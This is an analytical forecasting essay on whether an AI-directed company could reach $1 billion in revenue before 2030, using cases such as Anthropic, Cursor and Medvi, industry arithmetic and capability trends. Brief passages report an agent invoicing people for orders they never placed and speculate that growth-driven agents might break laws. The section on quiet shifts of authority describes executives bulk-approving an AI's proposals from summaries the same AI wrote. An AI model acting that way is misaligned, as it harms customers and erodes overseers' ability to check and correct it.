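Anthropic's reported revenue is lower than those run rates but has also risen very fast. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by about 4.6, and growth at that slower pace would take a company from $10 million in 2026 to about $1 billion in 2029. But Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, wrote in April that he could find no company in any industry or era that had grown as quickly as Anthropic at its size.

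Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, started in 2022. Sacra's *Cursor* estimates that the company's annualized revenue rose 12-fold during 2025, to $1.2 billion, and reached $4 billion in May 2026. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate through 2025, the company earned about $440 million that year, so 2026 is probably its first year above $1 billion. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

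Lovable, whose software lets people build apps by describing them, launched in November 2024. In June 2026 it had a run rate of $500 million and 146 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *Lovable*. In September a co-founder, Fabian Hedin, put revenue at $600 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Now you can have an agent navigate it*. In November Elena Verna, the company's head of growth, put it at "over $600 million". If Lovable kept growing at that pace, about 20% in five months, it would not reach a $1 billion run rate until early 2028.

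| Company | Started | Revenue | People employed | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | Thousands | Dario Amodei and the other co-founders |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | 2022 | $4 billion run rate, May 2026 | More than 300 in November 2025, about 700 by June 2026 | Michael Truell, under SpaceX since August 2026 |
| Lovable | 2024 | Over $600 million run rate, November 2026 | 146 in June 2026 | Its human founders |
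| Medvi, a telehealth seller | 2024 | $401 million in 2025 | 2, plus contractors | Matthew Gallagher, its owner |

Humans direct all of these companies. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, names Dario Amodei as chief executive. It also describes a special share that will give a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders.

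The software companies need far fewer workers than earlier ones did. Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months* compares Anysphere with Slack, which had roughly 2,500 employees at a $1 billion run rate, and Snowflake, which had more than 5,000 at $2 billion. Sulat calculates that Anysphere brings in $6.7 million per employee, but that figure uses a 2026 run rate and the November 2025 headcount. The June headcount in Amplifying (2026) gives about $5.7 million, which is still very high.

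Anthropic, Anysphere and Lovable also sold AI tools just as demand for them was growing rapidly. In *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026), Verna, the company's head of growth, gives much of the credit to the market. She had done the same job at Dropbox, SurveyMonkey and Amplitude, which did well but grew more slowly. An AI chief executive could be as good as any of these founders and still miss $1 billion if it chose a slower-growing market, such as furniture.

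### Medvi and its two employees

Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs and other medicines, in two months with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, according to Griffith's April 2026 New York Times profile, *How AI helped Medvi, a telehealth provider of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs*. (GLP-1 drugs, such as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitate a hormone that reduces appetite.) The profile reported sales of $401 million in 2025, the company's first full year, and projected $1.8 billion for 2026. The only employees were Gallagher and his brother Elliot.

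If the $1.8 billion projection is right, Medvi will have passed $1 billion in annual sales within about two years of opening, faster than Anthropic or Anysphere. But most of that revenue had not yet come in when the profile appeared in April.

The 2025 figure is more solid. Buntz (2026) notes in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that the newspaper saw the company's financial records. Medvi also reported 250,000 customers by the end of the year, or about $1,600 each, which is believable for several months of weight-loss drugs. One search-marketing professional doubted the figures because Medvi's website seemed to have far too few visitors. It is also unclear how much of the money is Medvi's own revenue. If Medvi only arranges sales for a pharmacy, proper accounts might count just its share of each payment, as with the travel site that books hotel rooms.

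#### Who does the work

Gallagher used AI to write Medvi's software and website, make advertisements and handle customer service, according to Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* (2026). Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, managed the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Medvi also paid contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies.

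Medvi also relied partly on outside firms to find customers. *The MEDVi Files* (Keeler, 2026) describes a lawsuit by The Offer, a Canadian marketing firm that Medvi paid for each new customer. The Offer said it brought Medvi "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue a month. If that is right, one contractor brought in most of Medvi's sales, which averaged $33 million a month in 2025. Gallagher told Business Insider that such outside marketers handled "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. The Offer was suing over unpaid bills and had a reason to exaggerate, but even by Gallagher's estimate, outsiders did a lot of the selling.

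Medvi therefore has only two employees, but it also relies on an unpublished number of outside doctors, pharmacists, engineers and marketers who spend their working days on its customers. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* rejects the claim that Medvi's story proves AI replaces workers. That goes slightly too far, since AI did work that Gallagher would otherwise have had to hire people to do, but we can learn almost nothing about AI's productivity by dividing Medvi's sales by two.

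#### Who makes the decisions

Gallagher, not an AI, runs Medvi. He chose its partners, hired his brother to take over communications, and told the court in the dispute with The Offer that Medvi "has the funds to pay the due balance but chooses not to". No published account describes an AI making a decision of that kind for the company. Medvi is nearly a one-person company, and Altman said in an email to the Times that he had won his bet about such companies.

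Its structure could still suit an AI. An agent would find it very hard to run a hospital or a pharmacy, but buying a ready-made service from OpenLoop mostly takes emails, contracts and payments. According to exhibits that Keeler describes, OpenLoop gives prospective partners suggested page layouts and marketing plans, which an agent could follow, along with prescribing, drug supply and payment systems.

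One obstacle is that an AI has no assets to pledge, so it could not personally guarantee its company's payments as Gallagher did in Medvi's contract with The Offer. Because of his guarantee, a judge in March 2026 allowed The Offer to secure its claim of just over $1 million against his assets as well as the company's. An AI-run company would have to pay in advance, put up a deposit, or find a human willing to risk their own money on the AI's decisions.

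#### Disputes over its conduct

Medvi's methods have drawn several lawsuits and a warning from a regulator. On 20 February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a letter warning that a website had falsely implied that Medvi made its drugs and that the agency had approved or evaluated them. Medvi replied that a marketing affiliate owned the website and that it had never received such a letter. Buntz points out that the letter is addressed to Medvi and includes one of its email addresses.

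Buntz also found more than 5,000 active Facebook and Instagram ads mentioning Medvi, many of them from doctors who appear not to exist, such as "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher said company policy required advertisers to disclose or avoid AI-generated doctors, and that Medvi tried to remove affiliates' ads that broke this rule. In separate lawsuits, consumers accuse Medvi of sending or benefiting from illegal texts and emails. Medvi has denied sending unlawful texts.

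These disputes make Medvi a doubtful model even for a human founder. US law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs, with exceptions that include shortages, and the shortages of the two main GLP-1 drugs had ended by February 2025. Sellers have since relied on altered versions, such as ones with added vitamin B12, but the FDA considers that these may still be copies. In June 2026 the agency sent 25 more warning letters to telehealth companies (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also sued Hims & Hers, a much better-known telehealth company, over its privacy and billing practices (Perrone, *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data*, 2026). Hims disputes the claims.

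An agent told to grow as fast as possible might take the same shortcuts, much as one of Bottleneck Labs' agents invoiced people who had ordered nothing. Regulators could then shut the business down before it completed a full year at $1 billion.

### What $1 billion requires in different industries

How quickly a company can grow depends a great deal on what it sells. The prices and fees below are hypothetical but ordinary.

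| Business | One way to earn $1 billion in a year | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 4.2 million people each pay $20 a month | Rivals, and large customers' caution |
| Online retail | 20 million orders at $50 each | Stock, delivery and advertising costs |
| Websites that sell advertising | 200 billion advertisement views at $5 per thousand | People's attention |
| Investment management | Fees of 1% on $100 billion of clients' money | Trust, licences and returns |
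| Commodity trading | Buying and reselling $20 million of goods every week | Credit, and finding reliable buyers |

Software suits an AI-run company best. AI agents are already good at making it, and serving another customer costs little unless the product uses a lot of computing. Anysphere grew without a traditional sales force because developers tried Cursor and recommended it to colleagues. That would help an AI chief executive, which cannot meet clients in person. But large companies now provide about 60% of Cursor's revenue, according to Sacra, and they usually want to know who is responsible for a supplier before signing a big contract.

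A few large customers could be enough to bring a new company $1 billion in revenue. Willison cites an anonymous AI consultant who told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. That spending was a mistake, but two such months would add up to $1 billion.

A retailer has to pay for goods before customers buy them. If goods cost 60% of their selling price and are stored for 60 days, a retailer with $1 billion in annual sales has about $99 million tied up in stock. During tenfold growth, it must also use this month's income to buy stock for next month's much larger sales. Suppliers may give it credit, or ship directly to customers as Medvi's partners do, but the retailer then has less profit and less control over quality.

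An AI can write a million web pages cheaply, but it can't give people more time to look at them. It would also depend on search engines and social networks that remove junk. An advertising agency avoids that problem, but its revenue is normally just its commission. At a 15% commission, it would have to manage $6.7 billion of clients' advertising a year to reach $1 billion in revenue.

An AI may have a speed advantage in finance, but a trading firm's revenue is usually its gains, not the total value of its trades. A firm that starts with $1 million and doubles its money every year has $8 million after three years. To earn $1 billion at a 10% return, it would need $10 billion to invest. Investors commit that much money slowly, and mostly to people with long track records.

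Commodity trading may be the easiest route in theory, because a company that owns the fuel or metal it resells can usually count the full sale price as revenue. If it turned over $20 million of capital every week, it could report $1.04 billion in annual sales while making almost no profit. An AI could do much of the work by email and phone. The sales would count toward the $1 billion if the buyers were genuine outside customers, but a wealthy owner would have to supply the capital and accept the risk that a shipment never arrives. The route is plausible mainly because somebody might try it for the publicity.

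### Many small businesses under one owner

A company could also try to reach $1 billion by having agents run many small businesses. In Andon Labs' MMM-Bench, 15 businesses averaged about $55 in sales over 77 hours. At that pace, each would take in about $6,300 a year, so the company would need roughly 160,000 of them to reach $1 billion.

At the same pace, each business would lose an average of about $20,800 a year, so a company with 160,000 of them would lose about $3.3 billion a year before paying for computing. Using only the results of Claude Fable 5.2, which sold the most, reduces the number to about 63,000 businesses and the loss to about $1.5 billion.

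Three days in December are a poor guide to a whole year, and a surviving business would probably sell more as it gained reviews and repeat customers. But results could get worse with scale. Thousands of agents selling same-day funeral programmes would bid against each other for the same Google advertising space. And if Google or a payment company banned the owner, all the businesses could close at once.

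A better plan would be to start many businesses and keep only the ones that succeed. Suppose each attempt costs $1,000, and one in 1,000 becomes a business with $1 million in yearly sales. Reaching $1 billion in yearly sales would then take 1,000 successes, or about a million attempts, which would cost $1 billion. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, the cost would drop to $100 million, which a large investor could afford. Nobody knows the real success rate, and data from 15 businesses over three days are too limited to estimate it.

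Human owners have found it hard to run several businesses at once, partly because their attention runs out. In Never Enough's *Sixty percent of everything I touched failed*, the owner of the design agency MetaLab recalls running several start-ups at the same time, all disorganised and burning through cash. He would hire a team for a new idea the same day, then get bored with it within a week. He lost $10 million on one project management app. An AI might avoid the boredom, because separate agents could give every business constant attention, but the cash would run out just as fast if customers didn't want the products.

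An AI-run company could buy businesses that already have customers instead of finding its own, and Skyfall AI is already buying businesses on a small scale. If sellers wanted a price equal to one year's sales, buying $1 billion in annual revenue would cost $1 billion, far more than the $2 million Skyfall has set aside. If a human owner decided which businesses to buy, fund and close, the group would be human-run even if AI agents ran every website.

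### Whether AI could break the growth records

The best argument for faster growth is that companies can copy software. A chain that opens 500 branches must find and train 500 managers, some of whom will be bad. An AI-run chain with one good AI manager could copy its model, instructions and notes to every branch in a day. Agents can also work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an employee on a 40-hour week, and a company that uses them doesn't need to raise much money for salaries. On this view, past companies' growth rates reflect how slowly humans hire and organise, so they are a poor guide to how fast an AI-run company could grow.

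There is some evidence that AI can manage well. A year after Andon Labs installed its AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's office, the company's Lukas Petersson told Fortune that he didn't think "humans can do much better", though he has an interest in saying so. Even if he is right, good management can increase a machine's sales only so far, because demand for snacks in an office is limited. At $12,000 in sales per machine each year, a company would need more than 83,000 machines to reach $1 billion, and somebody would have to build them, find places for them and fill them. An AI that works all night would also still have to wait for customers to reply.

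An AI-run company's rivals can usually rent the same models. If its agent discovers a profitable product, agents at other companies may be selling it within days, and customers will get most of the benefit through lower prices. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports that people have created more than 60 million projects with its software, and Stan reports that eight in ten of its users plan to make money from what they build. Even Anthropic faces this pressure, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026.

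This objection is weaker if an AI developer keeps its strongest model to itself and uses it to run a company. The developer would have plenty of money and a lead for some months. But it would have to prefer running that company to selling access to the model, and selling access to models already brings in far more than $1 billion.

Capital limits some companies much more than others. Anthropic has raised about $130 billion, by Sacra's count, and has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Expensive short-term computing helped push it to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Anysphere raised $3.38 billion. Medvi could start with $20,000 because other firms already had the doctors and pharmacies it needed. An AI-run start-up would probably have to rely on other firms in the same way, since investors have little reason to give billions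 to a chief executive with no record.

Trust may take longest to build. According to Franzen, Anthropic cautions investors in its filing that the law has not settled when a company must honour what its agent does, or whether courts will enforce contract terms that cap liability. Another risk it lists is that agents may work too fast for people to check. These warnings come from a company that hopes to sell millions of AI collaborators, and a cautious corporate buyer could read them as reasons not to depend on a supplier run by an AI.

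Cheap products can avoid some of that caution. Nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 have employees who use Lovable, and Constantin reports that staff often found it themselves. An AI-run software company could spread in the same way by selling $20 monthly subscriptions. To reach $1 billion in revenue in 2029, it would need about 4.2 million subscribers paying throughout the year.

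## How a large existing company could pass to AI direction

An established company already has the sales that a start-up would need years to build, so it could meet the target just by changing who makes its decisions. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* (2025) covers more than 8,700 multinational groups that filed a tax report for 2022 required of groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, or about $790 million at that year's exchange rate. Some of these groups have less than $1 billion in revenue, but the count leaves out large companies that operate in only one country and groups based in the many countries that supplied no data. Thousands of companies almost certainly have revenue above $1 billion.

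Only one company would need to hand its direction to an AI. If each of 8,700 companies had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in time, the probability that at least one did would be 58%. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the probability would be 8%. Nobody knows the real chance. Most boards would refuse for similar reasons, so the large number of candidates raises the probability less than this calculation suggests.

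The AI also has to direct the company for a full financial year, so it must take over well before 2030. A company that reports by calendar year would need its AI in charge by 1 January 2029, about 25 months from early December 2026. Many American retailers end their financial year in January, so their last qualifying year starts in February 2028, only 14 months away.

### How authority could shift without an announcement

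A board could vote to put an AI in charge, but the change could also come from a series of small choices about how to use software. At first, the planning staff at a supermarket chain might ask an AI for five possible sites for a new store, and the chief executive would still choose among them.

The AI's suggestions turn out well, so the company starts building its budget from them, and a manager who wants something different has to argue for it. Objecting takes effort and is embarrassing if the AI was right, while nobody blames a manager for going along. So fewer managers object, even though they know as much about the business as before.

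The AI then produces proposals faster than people can study them. Executives approve sixty at a time on Monday mornings, relying on summaries the same AI wrote. Eventually the chief executive spends most of her time on speeches, regulators and staff meetings, and learns of many decisions only when she has to explain them.

| Step | Who settles most decisions | Level of AI direction | What an outsider might notice |
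|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the options | Human executives | Below B | Job advertisements for planners who work with AI |
| Its recommendation becomes the default | Depends on how well managers can challenge it | Possibly B | Fewer planning staff, and faster changes to prices |
| Humans approve in bulk | The AI | B, if it initiates and settles more than half the decisions by value for a full year | Big decisions stall when the AI is offline |
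| The chief executive becomes a spokesperson | The AI | B, or C if the board and owners also stop intervening | Little changes when she leaves |

Each of these signs has other possible explanations. A company may cut its planning staff simply to save money.

The company could cross the level B threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose the chain makes executive decisions worth $1 billion a year, including $450 million in stock budgets and $150 million in price cuts. In 2027 it leaves the stock budgets to the AI, which gives the AI 45% of the total. In 2028 it adds price cuts, and the AI's share rises to 60%. The staff may see this as extending a successful program to one more department. If the arrangement lasts through 2029, an AI will have run the company for a full year.

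Taking the decisions back could be difficult if the planning staff have left and the executives have stopped following the details.

### The Cambridge experiment and later tests

Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir, Shahzad Ansari and Amal Zahra described the best-known contest between an AI and human managers in "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs", published in the Harvard Business Review. The contest ran from February to July 2024 and had 344 participants, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). The human players were students and managers at a South Asian bank, not chief executives.

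Each player ran a car company in a simulation based on real US sales data. Every round offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Players tried to raise the company's market value and avoid being dismissed by a virtual board for as long as possible. OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed the two best students and the two best managers on almost every measure. Vlamis reported in *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment* that Mudassir thought personal taste handicapped the humans. People had preferences about the shape of a car, while GPT-4o looked for whatever combination customers wanted most.

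The virtual board still dismissed GPT-4o sooner than any of the students. The model had pursued maximum growth and profit before the simulated pandemic arrived, while the best students had grown more carefully and could adapt. heise online reports that the bank managers made the same mistake as the AI and were also dismissed sooner than the students. But according to Vlamis's article, both the executives and the students coped better than the model, so it is unclear whether experienced managers had any advantage in the crisis.

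The experiment tested one model, now long out of date, in one game that Mudassir's own company had designed. Later research is mixed. Allen and McDonald (2026) compared 34 models with 249 MBA students in a strategy exercise that business schools use. In it, a battery company must balance present profits against investment in new technology, which is close to the trade-off GPT-4o got wrong. They found that newer models generally did better.

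*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested 11 models and two human experts in a simulation of a finance chief's job. The humans kept their companies alive to the end and scored $152.2 million, against $78.8 million for the best model. The models' companies survived in only 16% of runs, and five of the models failed every time. This is good evidence that models often run out of money when they plan over long periods. It doesn't show how large the gap between models and humans is today, because the best performer was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the test came out in March 2026, before the strongest models of late 2026.

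In all these simulations, the designer has already fixed which choices succeed, a weakness that *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out. Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar, and two colleagues avoided this by asking models to predict the success of 30 live crowdfunding projects. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, so the outcomes could not be in that data. The models made 870 comparisons, enough to compare every pair twice, and outperformed the human forecasters, according to University of Michigan News' *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*.

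Choosing which ventures to back is part of a chief executive's work, and it is easier to test than most of the job because the forecaster doesn't have to carry out the plan or deal with rivals' reactions. Csaszar (2026), in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, argues that AI can do strategy if companies find ways to check strategic choices. He doesn't expect it to be enough for a chief executive to ask a model for the next move.

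### A board's reasons to agree or refuse

A handover could gain a company far more through better decisions than through saving the chief executive's salary. The American groups in the OECD's data average $10.8 billion in revenue, so a $20 million pay package would be less than 0.2% of sales. Decisions that raised the profit margin by one percentage point would add $108 million a year. Speed is also valuable, at least to an airline or online retailer that changes prices constantly, though it would matter less to a company that spends ten years building a power station.

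Directors could test an AI for a year by having it record the decisions it would make while humans continued to run the company. Comparing its decisions with theirs would work well for prices and stock levels but badly for acquisitions, because nobody can observe the results of a purchase that the company didn't make. A trial throughout 2027 would leave 2028 to transfer the decisions before 2029, the last qualifying year. Boards rarely move that fast on something so unusual, but they could if a rival gave an AI control of its prices and visibly took customers, because shareholders would want to know why their own company was waiting.

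The directors have much less to gain than the shareholders. If the AI added $100 million in profit, a director with few shares would receive almost none of it, but she could be sued and lose her reputation if the AI caused a disaster. A board can dismiss a failed human chief executive and promise a fresh start, but if an AI failed, the directors who installed it would appear to be at fault.

Other groups could also object. Insurers that cover directors against lawsuits might raise their prices or refuse to cover losses caused by an unsupervised AI. Bank regulators, which often vet senior managers individually, would have no human chief executive to vet. Executives who had hoped to become chief executive might leave. Sandle (2026) reports in *Who should lead in the age of AI?* that Canadians are cautious about AI executives, and argues that the damage to a company's reputation could outweigh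 the benefits of replacing human executives.

Most of these objections apply to an open handover. A board that keeps a human chief executive and lets her follow the AI's direction gets most of the benefit and still has somebody to dismiss. A quiet shift to level B is therefore more likely than a public appointment. It would also be harder to prove, because a company that keeps a human chief executive to reassure investors will not want to disclose that she no longer makes the decisions.

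Surveys of executives give little idea of how far companies have already moved toward AI direction. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* cites a poll in which 94% of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. A chief executive with just one weak director could agree with that, and the question was about advice, which a company can get from an AI without letting it decide anything.

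Researchers at the business schools Wharton and INSEAD also had human groups and a team of AI agents discuss the same business case as if they were boards. Evaluators rated the AI board much higher on the quality of its decisions and its use of evidence, but they judged only the discussion and could not see how the decisions would have worked out. The human boards lost focus and overlooked data. If real boards do the same, they would be a weak check on an AI chief executive.

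### What the heads of AI companies have said

Some technology executives think AI could one day do their jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the BBC in 2025 that his role was "maybe one of the easier things" for an AI to do one day. He did not say when, or which parts of the job he meant.

In an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Sam Altman said OpenAI should be the first big company with an AI CEO. He said he uses the idea as a thought experiment when designing the company, asking what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, and what stands in the way. In February 2026 he told Forbes about an unusual succession plan that reflected how far he thinks AI could go, according to Agarwal (2026) in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*. That month he also told an audience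 in New Delhi that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". He thought early versions might be only a couple of years away, as Angelo reported in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (2026).

By mid-2026 Altman was saying that people "don't really want an AI CEO", because they want to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* calls this a reversal. It is partly consistent with the earlier interview, in which he expected public trust to lag well behind AI's ability and offered to keep the public role himself. But he also said that AIs seem to struggle deeply with a kind of judgement that people are very good at. A human spokesperson wouldn't resolve that doubt about whether an AI could do the job.

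In November 2026 executives at rival companies argued over a much broader handover to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and often should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

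Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He accused rivals he didn't name of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

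None of them was discussing who should run a company. An AI chief executive under a human board falls between Amodei's two cases. The board delegates the work and can take it back, as with a task, but the work has no natural end and affects thousands of people who never agreed to it. The dispute still matters for the forecast because it makes going first riskier. If Meta or OpenAI appointed an AI chief executive now, critics would quote Wang or Altman against the company.

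### Owners who face the fewest obstacles

A private owner has no public shareholders to persuade and could buy a suitable company for much less than its annual revenue. A wholesaler with $1 billion in sales and a 2% profit margin earns $20 million a year, so at ten times its annual profit it would cost $200 million. An investor who wanted to show that an AI can run a large company could buy the wholesaler and put an AI in charge the next day, with the revenue already in place. Lenders and suppliers might then demand stricter terms, and a business with such a thin margin could not absorb many mistakes.

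Skyfall AI's purchases follow the same plan on a tiny scale. Gil reports that Skyfall uses its website to invite owners of software businesses with paying customers to get in touch if they are ready to hand the business over. The wholesaler would cost 200 times Skyfall's original budget of up to $1 million, and would come with warehouses, drivers and many more employees.

Founders who control most of a listed company's votes can overrule investors who object to an AI chief executive. But they usually arranged that control because they wanted to make the decisions themselves, so few are likely to hand them to an AI. A founder who is tired of the work or close to retirement would be more likely to do so.

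AI developers have the strongest models, staff who already trust those models, and a commercial reason to show that they work. Anthropic said Claude had written more than 90% of its code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is mostly carrying out other people's decisions, so this figure does not mean Claude directs the company. Anthropic would also be an awkward place to begin, because many of its most important executive decisions are about building the next model, and Amodei has named AI that builds its successors without adequate human supervision as a reason to slow down or stop.

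A developer could avoid that problem by giving an AI a subsidiary that only sells an existing product. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that a significant division of OpenAI could be 85% run by AIs within a "small single-digit number of years". Three years from that interview would be October 2028, which would leave 2029 for a full year of sales. A separate subsidiary could count as an AI-run company, though a division would not. The subsidiary could be small relative to its parent, since $1 billion was only about 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

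Trading firms have let software choose their trades for decades, and they can often see within days whether a decision made money. They also tend to have few employees for their size. But individual trades are routine transactions, like a supermarket's stock orders. To reach level B, an AI would have to decide which markets to enter, how much to borrow and how much money each strategy receives. Owners who already accept losses caused by software may find this a smaller step than boards at other companies would. Forecasters could disagree about whether a firm's trading gains count as revenue from outside customers, and most trading firms are too secretive for outsiders to confirm who made the decisions.

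## Forecasts and the probability before 2030

The closest published forecast comes from will_aldred's Metaculus question on when an AI CEO will first openly run a company above a given market value. In late 2025, the forecasters' median date was August 2050 for a company worth more than $1 billion and June 2065 for one worth more than $1 trillion.

A biotech start-up with no sales could satisfy the Metaculus question, because the threshold is market value rather than revenue. The word "openly" matters even more, because it excludes companies where an AI quietly takes over while a human keeps the title of chief executive, which is the most likely way for a large company to come under AI control.

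Only 18 people had made a forecast. Even if they were a random sample of well-informed people, the confidence interval (about 97%) for the median forecast of all such people would run from the fifth-earliest to the fifth-latest of their answers. They also have little reason to keep their forecasts up to date, since the question stays open until 2100 and many of them will never learn whether they were right.

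In December 2024, when 17 people had answered will_aldred's question, the middle half of their combined forecast ran from March 2033 to July 2087, apparently for the $1 billion threshold. The forecast also gave a 10.7% chance of a date before January 2025, which was weeks away. Removing that 10.7% and rescaling the rest leaves a 16% chance between January 2025 and March 2033. Two of those years have passed without a clear case. If that 16% is spread evenly over the period, about 6% falls in 2027 to 2029. This is a crude calculation from a few old forecasts, but it is more useful here than the 2050 median, which doesn't show the chance of an early date.

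### Forecasts of related events

Other public forecasts are about headcount. Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025) gave a 6% chance before 2030, from 60 forecasters. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* stood at 37% in April 2025. Both figures predate the New York Times profile of Medvi and its two employees. A human could run either kind of company, so neither forecast is strong evidence about whether an AI will run one.

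Sam Altman has been bolder. When Tyler Cowen interviewed him in October 2025, Cowen predicted that there would be billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AIs within two and a half years, by about April 2028. Altman replied that AI could do it sooner, according to Futurism's *CPU vs CEO*. But Altman has a commercial interest in AI, and he has since said that people don't want an AI CEO.

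One of Saxo Bank's deliberately unlikely predictions for 2026 was that a Fortune 500 company would appoint an AI chief executive. In *A Fortune 500 company names an AI model as CEO*, Chanana imagined a board giving the model signing authority within strict limits, while a human "CEO-of-record" co-signed its actions. Routine decisions would go ahead automatically and others would wait for a human. No Fortune 500 company had announced such an appointment by early December 2026, but the design is realistic and could reach level B if the humans rarely changed the model's decisions.

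The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers what AI will be able to do, not whether companies will appoint it as chief executive. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

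The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen in 2039 or earlier, which makes the overall chance about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). The chance they would give to a date before 2030 must be smaller.

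The panel's dates are only loosely related to the date of the first AI-run company. A furniture retailer could hand over its pricing and stock budget to an AI that can't beat the best lawyers and physicists, or refuse to hand them over to one that can. The panel's dates also depend on the definition. According to *What will happen in 2026*, a Metaculus forecast in December 2025 put AGI at May 2033. That is 17 years before the experts' median.

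### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it then fits a curve for each model. The chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* can be written as:

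*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, and *b* measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes 80% of 10-hour tasks and about 95% of two-hour tasks.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If task length kept doubling at that rate from 40 hours, it would reach about 5,300 hours by January 2029, or more than two and a half years of full-time work.

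Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, have also risen quickly. The top score was 154 in mid-December 2025, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The 20-point rise took under 11 months, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Costs are falling too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an agent that costs $720 a month today would cost about $4 a month in two years, although companies may well spend the savings on stronger models.

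AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research and saw no clear bottleneck. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

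Forecasters have often been too cautious about these measurements. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By November it was about a work week. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. A preview of Claude Mythos had already reached three hours and six minutes at that success rate in May 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought that to eight hours by early October.

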